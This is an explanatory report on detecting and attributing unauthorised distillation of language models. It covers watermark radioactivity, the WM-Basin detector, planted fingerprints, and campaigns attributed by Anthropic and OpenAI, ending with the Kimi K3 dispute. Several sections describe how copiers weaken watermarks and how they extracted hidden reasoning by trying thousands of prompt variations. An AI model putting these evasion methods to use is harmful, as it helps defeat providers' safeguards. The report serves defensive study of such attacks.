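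The software can favor green words by adding a fixed amount to their scores before the model chooses. If the model is evenly split between a green word and one that isn't green, adding 2 raises the chance of the green word to 88%. If the model is 99.9% sure of a word that isn't green, adding 2 changes its choice less than 1% of the time, so predictable text carries little of the mark. Other watermarks keep the model's probabilities unchanged and replace the random number that settles each choice with one computed from the key and the preceding words.

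### Radioactivity

A student trained on marked text can pick up some of the preference for green words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, called this effect *radioactivity*, a term from earlier work on images. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. Even when only 5% of the training text was marked, a test with access to the student's weights detected the effect with a p-value below 0.00001.

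Counting green words in the student's own writing works badly as a test for the watermark. The green list after "the" is unrelated to the list after "beside", so the student can show a preference for green words only after words that appeared in the marked text. If each list depends on the previous three words, the student may rarely write the same three-word combinations again.

In a hypothetical case, a student model chooses green words 60% of the time after word combinations it has learned and 50% of the time elsewhere. If one word in a hundred follows a learned combination, the student chooses green words 50.1% of the time overall. An investigator scoring every word would need more than two million words to find an excess of three standard deviations. If the investigator scored only the words that follow learned combinations, 225 of them would be enough, or about 22,500 words of text.

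Sander and colleagues' test for outsiders uses this shortcut, scoring a word only if the words before it also appear in marked text that the owner has generated. An investigator with the student's weights can do much better by feeding the teacher's marked text into the student and recording which word the student would choose at each point. Every combination of preceding words is then one that the teacher has used. The test scores each combination once and skips any that appeared earlier in the same input, because the student could copy the word that followed it.

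The owner's records also help. With 5% marked data, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on 0.1% of the answers in those records, about 10⁻¹⁶ when it had trained on 5%, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it had trained on 10%. An owner who knows which accounts the copier used therefore has much stronger evidence than one who must search every answer it has served.

### WM-Basin

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermark Basins* that the counting test often fails when the investigator has only the student's text. Students of GPT-OSS-120B repeated only 65% of their two-word combinations, and the test caught 18% of these students at a 5% false-positive rate. Students of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 92%, and the test caught 93% of them.

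The team first studied student models whose weights they could see. They trained two copies of one model on the same teacher's answers, using watermarked answers for one copy and unmarked answers for the other. Comparing the two copies showed which part of the weight change came from the watermark. A small change to the weights in the watermark's direction erased the mark, but much larger changes in the direction of ordinary learning left it detectable. They call the region where the mark persists a *watermark basin*.

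Their detector, WM-Basin, released in October 2026, looks for the same direction using text alone.

1. Collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions in the field under investigation. Have the teacher answer 512 other questions with the true key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. Convert each set of answers into a *gradient* of one fixed small model, the *probe*. The gradient is the list of small weight changes that would make the probe more likely to write those answers.
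3. Remove the directions that all models share. The team computed gradients for answers from 43 unmarked models, found the 100 main directions in which they varied, and deleted these from every gradient.
4. Compare the suspect's remaining gradient with the one for each key, using the cosine of the angle between them, and see where the true key ranks.

The third step matters because every model that solves mathematics problems pushes the probe in much the same direction. In an invented example where each gradient has three numbers, the first number represents this shared direction.

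| | Gradient | Cosine with suspect | Cosine after removing the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | (10, 1, 0) | | |
| True key | (10, 1, 0.5) | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| Decoy key | (10, −1, 0.5) | 0.979 | −0.89 |

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoy keys that score at least as high as the true key) / (number of decoy keys + 1).

If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the true key is effectively another random key, equally likely to take any rank among the decoys. With 99 decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. To get a p-value of 0.001, the true key must outscore all of 999 decoys. If three of those decoys scored higher, the p-value would be 4/1,000.

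The formula has the same form as in the test that trains shadow models on the teacher's logs, but here the comparison set consists of keys instead of trained models. Building the bank of 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on one graphics processor, but the owner can reuse it for every suspect, and testing each further suspect takes under two hours. The bank also has enough decoys to correct for testing 20 suspects.

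In the main test, the team trained 1,200 students from 24 starting models on one teacher's mathematical reasoning. The teacher used the TextSeal watermark. *TextSeal (2026)* had already shown that this watermark passes to students whose weights the investigator can examine. The table gives the share of students detected from their text.

| Tokens the key looks back | WM-Basin, 1% false positives | Counting, 1% false positives | WM-Basin, 0.1% false positives | Counting, 0.1% false positives |
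|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1.3% |

WM-Basin is far better than the counting test, especially when the key depends on the previous three tokens. Even at 45% detection and 0.1% false positives, about 82% of its flags would be correct if one suspect in a hundred were a copy. It also keeps improving as the investigator collects more text, whereas the counting test peaked at about half a million tokens and then got worse. Both tests get weaker if the developer sets the teacher to choose its most likely words more often, but the counting test weakens much more.

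Chang and colleagues conclude that WM-Basin mostly misses students that failed to learn mathematics, so a copier who evades it gives up the ability they wanted to copy. This is broadly true of the weakest students, but WM-Basin also missed most of the students that started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, even though they solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems. It caught only 24% of these students at the strictest threshold when the key looked back three tokens. The counting test did better on one weak model, Gemma-2-2B, where it caught 88% of students in the one-token setting and WM-Basin caught 7%.

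Detection also depends on the size of the LoRA add-on used to train the student, which is set by its rank. The students in the main test used an unusually large rank of 512. In the three-token setting, at a 1% false-positive rate, detection was 100% at rank 512 but only 16% at rank 16. This fits *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), which links easier detection to a closer fit to the marked data. A copier who used a small add-on would probably be much harder to detect.

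The false-positive guarantee holds only on average over random keys, so an owner's single key may do much worse. In a test of 1,000 keys on unmarked models at a nominal 5% rate, the typical key gave false alarms 4.3% of the time and the worst gave them 23% to 26% of the time. Some of that spread is chance, since each key had only 129 trials, but if every key had a true rate of 5%, the worst result would rarely exceed 13.5%. An owner should check the key against many unmarked models before accusing anyone, and ideally before marking any text with it.

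### Making the mark easier to learn

WM-Basin works with the watermark that a teacher already has. An owner can also choose a watermark that students will learn more readily. Xu, Robey and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (February 2026), which describes a watermark despite its title.

The owner doesn't know what model a copier will train, so the method uses a small open model, the *proxy*, in its place. For each possible next word, it estimates how much the proxy's preference for green words would grow if the proxy trained on that word. An exact calculation for every word in the vocabulary would be too slow. Xu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that training can change every word's score equally easily, which they prove only for a proxy that trains nothing but its last layer. The push given to each word is then proportional to

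q × (g − L),

where q is the proxy's probability for the word, g is 1 for a green word and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability of all the green words. In an invented example, the model is about to finish "The ferry left the". An ordinary watermark would push both green words equally.

| Next word | Green? | Proxy's probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbor | yes | 0.50 | 0.225 |
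| port | no | 0.30 | −0.165 |
| dock | no | 0.15 | −0.083 |
| quay | yes | 0.05 | 0.023 |

The new method pushes "harbor" ten times as hard as "quay" because a student model is much more likely to use "harbor". When the proxy gives one next word a probability near 1, all the pushes shrink toward zero, so the watermark barely changes answers that allow no choice of wording.

A stronger mark is easier to detect but makes the answers worse. In the team's examples from three strengths, the teacher solved about 80%, 60% and 40% of a set of school mathematics problems. In one comparison at equal teacher accuracy, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01, versus 0.09 for the ordinary watermark.

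In the most realistic test, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, and the owner had neither the student's weights nor its training data. The method detected 55% of the students with no false alarms, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. The test included only 100 unmarked students, so the true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. The owner must also be able to give the student a partial answer to continue, which some chat services don't allow.

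Both teachers in that test solved only about two thirds of the problems. Few companies would accept such a loss of accuracy for every customer, and Xu and colleagues expect owners to watermark only the answers to requests that look like an attempt to copy the model. The owner would have to spot those requests, and unmarked answers to any it missed would dilute the watermark in the student's training data. By contrast, the watermark in Chang and colleagues' tests caused no visible loss in what students learned, so an owner could use it for every customer.

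In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the owner instead rewrites the teacher's reasoning before returning it, planting a signature that students inherit. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scores the student's answers, but students trained on those scores still acquire a detectable mark. That would matter if copiers switched from collecting a model's answers to using it as a grader.

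### Marks built into the weights

A watermark that the owner's software adds to each answer is useless if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without that software. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a watermark built into the weights of mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The method trains three secretly chosen experts to favor words from one fixed green list. To test a text, the owner runs it through their own copy of the model to see where those experts would have been used, then counts the green words at those points.

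To test whether the mark survives distillation, the team had two marked models each write 40,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, and trained a Llama student on each set. Although the students have no experts, the test flagged 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's. It flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of the texts from control students, which learned from unmarked versions of the teachers.

These figures are the share of each student's texts that the test flagged, and they cover students of only two teachers. They aren't comparable with WM-Basin's 79%, which is a share of students. An investigator with 100 texts from one of these students would expect about 80 flags, compared with one or two from a control, and that would be overwhelming evidence of copying. But the students learned from about 20 million tokens of fully marked text, which is a favorable case for detection. The mark lowered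 the models' accuracy on standard tests by 0.4 points on average.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, planted a fingerprint in the structure of sentences instead of in particular words. They trained models to end their answers in one field, such as mathematics, with a conclusion that follows one of several private patterns. One pattern might relate a calculation to its result, whatever the wording. The owner asks 100 new questions in that field, and a language model judges whether each conclusion fits a pattern. The team estimated that unmarked models fit on at most 2.95% of questions. For a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the threshold is

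100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5,

which rounds up to 22. A student passed it when only 5% of its distillation data came from the marked field.

This mark should tolerate paraphrase better than a green list, since a rewritten sentence often keeps its structure. But the patterns are natural, not random, so a model that wasn't copied from the marked one could happen to use them often. The 2.95% estimate applies to such a model only if the unmarked models the team tested were similar to it.

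Independent researchers proposed another planted mark online in 2026. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to raise the probabilities of some of 256 secretly chosen tokens, and lower those of the others, whenever one of several chosen neurons was active. A smaller Qwen student that learned from the teacher's probabilities clearly inherited the pattern, but a student that learned only from its text did not pass the researchers' own threshold. The text-only student's p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after a correction for the unmarked teacher's behavior. This weak result matters more in practice so far, because anyone copying a commercial model usually gets only text.

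### What weakens the mark

Chang and colleagues tested several changes that a copier might make, and also what happens when an investigator asks questions from the wrong field. The table uses the easiest setting, where the key depends on one previous token, and a 5% false-positive rate, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance. Without any of the copier's changes, WM-Basin detected all the students.

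| Change | WM-Basin | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Light rewriting of the teacher's reasoning before training | 100% | 47% |
| Moderate rewriting | 33% | 7% |
| Thorough rewriting | 13% | 7% |
| Further training on unmarked mathematics in eight languages | 33% | 63% |
| Further training on unmarked programming and science answers | 3% | 39% |
| Investigator asks simpler mathematics questions | 29% | 35% |
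| Investigator asks programming questions | 12% | 50% |
| Investigator asks conversational questions | 11% | 22% |

Rewriting is the most serious problem for owners because copiers can do it easily without making the student model worse. Students trained on rewritten reasoning solved over 77% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the originals. The rewriter was another Qwen model, which any developer can download.

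The older counting test does better than WM-Basin after further training and when the investigator asks questions outside the subject area used for distillation. An owner should therefore run both tests, with a stricter threshold for each because a second test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The watermark is also harder to detect when the student trains on a mix of marked and unmarked answers. In the three-token setting, WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's training answers were marked, and detected more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. Sander and colleagues needed only 5% of the training data to be marked, but they had access to the student's weights.

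Compression did little harm to the watermark unless it also ruined the student. WM-Basin lost at most three points when the team stored the weights with less precision or deleted the smallest 10% of them. At the 5% threshold, it also detected every student after reinforcement learning. However, those runs changed the weights less than a tenth as much as the further training on unmarked text did, so they are weak evidence about a commercial model that has gone through months of reinforcement learning.

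Chang and colleagues argue that further training keeps the watermark from showing in the student's text but leaves it in the weights. In their tests, an investigator who had both the weights and the exact answers the students had trained on could still detect 92% to 100% of the students at the 5% threshold. On other questions, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. The team accepts in an appendix that the high figures show that the student still remembers its training text, not that the watermark survives in its weights.

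### Claude's watermark

Axios reported on 12 August 2026 that Anthropic's new models would watermark their text worldwide to comply with European Union rules (*Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*). Chang and colleagues also describe Claude models released from August 2026 as watermarked. Anthropic's pages confirm the watermarking, but the starting date depends on the model.

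Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, still described the mark as a feature of future models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that models launched in the EU on or after 2 August support marking from their first day, and that the company is adding it to older ones. It now lists 19 models. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. Text that Claude wrote before its model gained the watermark is unmarked, so a student model trained on that text would have no watermark to inherit.

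The mark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It changes the source of randomness used to choose each word but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Chang and colleagues tested SynthID on students of a much smaller teacher. At the 0.1% threshold, WM-Basin detected all of them when the key looked back one token and 78% when it looked back three, while counting detected 8% and 4%, respectively. Anthropic says only that its mark uses "a few words that come before", so the detection rate for Claude's mark could fall inside or outside that range. Neither of Anthropic's pages mentions testing other companies' models for the mark.

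Claude's watermark is likely to be weakest in code, where a wrong choice can break a program. That would make copiers harder to catch, since Anthropic says DeepSeek picked out requests from coding tools to forward to Claude. Comments and explanations around the code leave more room for the watermark.

A match in a student model would also need careful interpretation. Anthropic warns that Claude may only have translated or proofread a marked text, so a developer who used Claude to clean up its own data could add the mark by accident. A match from WM-Basin would be less likely to come from text collected from web pages, because the test hardly works unless much of the relevant training data is marked. But the developer might still have downloaded a large set of Claude's answers.

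The watermark can't show who collected those answers, because it contains nothing that identifies an account. To find out, Anthropic has to check its own records of who asked for them.

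## Attributing mass extraction campaigns from account traffic

An AI company's records show which account asked each question, but a laboratory that wants to copy the company's model can open thousands of accounts under false names. An investigator has to find out whether the accounts are coordinated and, if so, who runs them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such investigations, with better evidence that the accounts were coordinated than of who ran them.

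### One ordinary request, sent tens of thousands of times

In February 2026, Anthropic published a prompt similar to ones it had seen in copying campaigns. The prompt is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest customers might write something like that, so a filter that examines one request at a time has no basis for blocking it. The campaign becomes visible only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

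Copiers send repetitive requests because they are producing training data. A program can write the requests by filling in a template, so the structure of the prompt stays the same while the task changes. The requests also cover few subjects. A copier's accounts may ask for thousands of programming tasks and nothing else, whereas a student who uses Claude for programming will probably also ask about a rash or a holiday.

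The timing of requests can also connect accounts. Anthropic found synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods among accounts it linked to DeepSeek, and suspected that software was spreading the work among them. In an invented example, three accounts send 40, 35 and 25 requests a minute. The company bans the first, and the other two quickly rise to 55 and 45. The total is still 100, which would be unlikely if the customers were unrelated.

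Combining weak signs can give strong evidence. Suppose a company has a million accounts. One in 1,000 uses a certain template, and one in 500 shares a payment card with accounts in other names. If the two traits were independent, about two accounts would have both. If the company finds 400, something must connect those accounts.

The connection between the accounts may be innocent. A consulting firm could give 400 employees the same template and pay for all their accounts with one card, and most of them would start work at about nine. False names and stolen cards would make that explanation much less likely, but they wouldn't prove copying, because resellers who supply ordinary people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve hide their accounts in the same way.

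The number of requests per account is a poor way to identify a campaign. At the peak of a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day (an exchange is one request and its answer), while in one it attributes to Xiaomi they averaged about 13. Accounts in a campaign against OpenAI sent about two prompts a day over two days in late July. A limit low enough to stop them would also stop most paying customers.

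### Anthropic's figures

In February, Anthropic accused three laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven laboratories, including the same three. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" covers all 92 days.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
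|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
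| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | | |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure | | |

The September totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic doesn't say whether those 14 days were typical. For scale, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google disclosed a campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model. Alibaba's accounts would have sent that many in under two hours.

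Alibaba's figure also changed a great deal over the summer. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after June 5, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. That would mean Anthropic's bans did little to slow the campaign. Alternatively, Anthropic may have missed some older traffic in June and linked it to Alibaba later.

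A student model would have learned from fewer of Claude's answers than the exchange totals suggest, because not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June, and says that most of them cleaned up material Zhipu had already collected. Several laboratories also used Claude to grade answers or to help build their own software. All of this may still have helped them.

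### From a group of accounts to a company

Evidence that accounts act together points to whoever operates them, often a reseller. These resellers, known in the trade as *transfer stations*, pass customers' requests through accounts they control. One network that Anthropic found managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared payment card or network address could have pointed to any of the three, so identifying the laboratory requires more specific evidence.

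| Campaign | Evidence that the accounts acted together | Evidence naming the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot, February | Little described, and the accounts were of varied types | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax, February | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |
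| Alibaba, September | The same fixed instruction in each request, and a quick move to other accounts after a ban | None published |
| Xiaomi, September | More than 1,500 accounts behind proxy services | Conversations from Xiaomi's own models, and a surge as a free trial of one of them was ending |
| Moonshot, according to OpenAI | Many users whose prompts fitted one pattern | None published |

Request metadata includes details such as the network address a question came from and the software that sent it. A match with a named employee would be strong evidence, but Anthropic doesn't say which details matched. In February, Anthropic also used network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

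The timing evidence is weaker, because many honest customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out. MiniMax's switch is evidence only because Anthropic already suspected those accounts. Xiaomi's conversations are better evidence, since few others would have had a large supply of them. However, the routing services that carried many of those conversations may have kept copies.

The best evidence may be in the requests. Anthropic writes that Zhipu's employees switched from Claude Fable to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Anthropic couldn't have learned their motive from a network address, so it probably read about it in what the employees typed. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Requests like these could contain the names of files, projects and colleagues,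 and if they did, Anthropic has a much stronger case than the one it has published.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes attempts to obtain its models' *protected reasoning*, the working a model produces before it answers, which OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI traces the activity to the first week of July. It says the operators worked through interactions with the models and did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations.

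CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that on July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

A shared pattern and fast growth suggest coordination, but people who learn the same trick from one another would produce both too. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group was able to find it. OpenAI says it is unclear whether all the activity is related.

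OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and CyberScoop's report doesn't give its size. The headline of Downing (2026), *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, can blur this distinction by mentioning Moonshot alongside all 16,000 requests. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told the publication that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

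### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can look up MiniMax's product announcements, the dates of Xiaomi's free trial and the profiles of Moonshot's staff. But this information is evidence only when compared with the account records, which neither company has published. In the same September report, Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and app identifiers so that others could look for a network of fake dating apps, but it listed nothing similar for the distillation campaigns.

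Companies that accuse others of copying have fair reasons to withhold some of their evidence. Publishing the exact signs would show copiers what to change, and the requests contain other people's private data. But the companies also have an interest in the accusations. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it names, supports limits on chip exports to China, and cited the campaigns in February as an argument for those limits.

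Chinese critics have focused on motive. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime, where Tian used to run a research institute. China's commerce ministry, which had called the American accusations baseless, also described distillation as a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Both the accusations and the denials are hard to judge while the records stay private.

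Just Security notes that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. This gives some support to Anthropic's account, although OpenAI has much the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies may have sources that the companies lack, but at least one of their claims can't be right as written. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to want the underlying records.

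An independent auditor could examine the logs in confidence and report whether they support the attribution to the named laboratories. Even if they do, logs usually can't show that a laboratory trained a particular model on the answers it collected. Establishing that would require tests on the model itself.

### Transcripts bought from resellers

A laboratory can also buy Claude's answers from a reseller instead of sending requests itself. Suppose a student in Shanghai pays a reseller for access to Claude and asks for help with a broken program. The reseller saves the question and the answer, then sells both to a laboratory. Anthropic sees a real person's question, asked in their own words for an ordinary purpose. The next customer asks about something else, so the traffic lacks the repeated template and narrow subject that reveal a campaign.

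The market for this kind of access is large. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several people and sell the logs.

Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The reseller offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models.

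Anthropic may notice that an account belongs to a reseller and ban it, but it can't see where the saved transcripts go. It may have learned of SenseTime's purchases only because SenseTime used Claude to build its distillation software. A more careful buyer would use a different model for that work, and unless somebody leaked the sale, the only remaining evidence would be in the finished model.

Bought transcripts also weaken the tests on the finished model. The strongest tests need the exact questions and answers that the student may have learned from. Anthropic served the answers, but it can't tell which exchanges the reseller sold. A watermark would help, because a resold answer keeps its mark. An owner could watermark its answers to suspected resellers with a separate key, and a student that matched this key would probably have learned from those answers. But the mark fades when a student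 trains on a mixture, and bought transcripts may be only a small part of it.

Attribution is also harder because some resellers charge for a leading model but send the requests to a cheaper one, as Uren reports and the audit of shadow APIs suggested. A laboratory could therefore buy "Claude" transcripts that another model wrote, and an accurate test of its finished model might identify a teacher model that the laboratory never meant to copy.

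### Defenses and what they cost

Anthropic and OpenAI use classifiers to recognize suspicious requests or accounts, and both ban accounts in groups. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI removes thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of linked accounts a week. Neither company has published a false-positive rate for its bans.

A classifier's false positive rate matters because copiers are rare among customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts and copiers run 20,000 of them. A classifier catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It flags 18,000 copiers' accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so if the company banned every flagged account, more than a third of the bans would be mistakes. If it banned only flagged accounts that share a payment card with other flagged accounts, which is true of half the flagged copiers' accounts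 and 1% of the flagged honest ones, it would ban 9,000 copiers' accounts and about 100 honest ones. It would miss more than half of the copiers' accounts, but about 99% of its bans would be correct.

The US advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Both are reasonable signs of a shared account, but an enthusiastic programmer in the first week of a new plan may show them too, so they are better grounds for a closer look than for a ban.

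Anthropic can require a customer to verify their identity when it detects signs of reselling or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because copiers often used those programs. The stricter checks burden some of the people these programs were meant to help. Meanwhile, resellers generate false identity documents, and Uren reports that some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass the check in person. The checks make fraud more expensive, but a reseller can spread the cost over many customers.

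Both companies also limit what a copier can get from each answer. Claude now shows customers only a summary of its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, protecting the exact reasoning matters for cybersecurity in particular. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports the supporting experiment, in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. OpenAI also reported that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

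Even if a company blocks most attempts, a copier needs only one method that keeps working. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different approach, and then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. If one attempt in 500 worked, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. The company has to notice the testing and block the methods that work before the copier can use them at scale.

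O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to see when an automated process is going wrong. A summary may leave out the step that would have warned them. Hidden reasoning also makes copying harder for outsiders to investigate. DistillDetect, one of the tests on finished models, failed when it had only a teacher's final answers. Because the owner keeps the full record, accusations will depend even more on evidence that only the accuser can see. Both companies have also restricted changes to earlier parts of conversations that contain reasoning, which could inconvenience developers whose software edits or shortens long conversations.

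The advisory's most questionable suggestion is to make the answers given to suspected copiers less useful for training. The advisory also says that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. An honest customer flagged by mistake probably has no such system and might never learn why the answers got worse.

There is a stronger case for sharing signs of abuse between companies, because a copier can divide its work among them. Anthropic says that Zhipu had another company's model solve hacking exercises and used Claude to grade the solutions, so each company would have seen only half of the operation. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI has passed information to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing can also keep a copier from moving to the provider with the weakest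 safeguards, as Zhipu did. But it also spreads mistakes, and a customer whom one company wrongly lists could lose access to several services at once.

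## The dispute over whether Kimi K3 was copied from Claude

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later, the White House accused the company of copying it from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best publicly available model. The accusation makes three claims, which are that Moonshot took Claude's answers, that it trained K3 on them, and that this training explains K3's ability. The public evidence is fairly good for the first claim and weaker for the second, and there is almost none for the third.

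K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on July 26, so anyone with enough hardware can run and study K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark and second only to Fable 5 on another, which tests models as agents doing office work. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. According to CyberScoop, Moonshot conceded on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall.

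### The accusation and the fifteen days

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made the accusation on X on July 22. CyberScoop notes that he gave no details of how the government knew. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless" the next day. They objected that officials had shown no justification for it, and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright objection may be right, but it concerns whether copying would be theft, not whether the copying happened.

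Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a different defense, writing that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, dates Fable 5's general launch to June 9. The gap was therefore about five weeks, unless Xian was counting from a later stage of the release.

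Five weeks is still too short to train a model of this size from scratch, so K3's basic abilities almost certainly predate Fable 5. But developers usually train a model on general text for months and then on selected answers for a much shorter time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in that last stage, or answers from older Claude models, which had been available for longer. Xian's argument is therefore good evidence against the claim that K3 got its basic abilities from Fable 5, but weak evidence against the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on some of Claude's answers.

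China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval in its first reply, which The Express Tribune (2026) covered on July 27. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the ministry calls the accusations a double standard and says they were made without "any actual evidence". CSET points out that the ministry rejected the charge of distillation while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

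### The September advisory

On September 8, the NSA, CISA, and FBI repeated the accusation in a joint advisory, writing that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3 and answers from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. They gave no quantity, date or source for the claim about K3.

Anthropic published its own findings two days later, and they don't match. It wrote that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed customer requests to Opus, the model class below Fable. According to the introduction, only one distillation case involved a Fable-class or Mythos-class model, and Zhipu is the only laboratory that Anthropic describes as targeting Fable. Anthropic also names three versions of Alibaba's Qwen as trained on Claude's answers, but no version of Kimi. Its total of 23 million exchanges for Moonshot covers May to July, so some must have come too late to be used in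 training K3.

The agencies may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked. Moonshot could also have bought Fable 5 transcripts from resellers, which Anthropic would have had trouble tracing. Or the agencies may have been wrong, as they were about some items in their list for DeepSeek.

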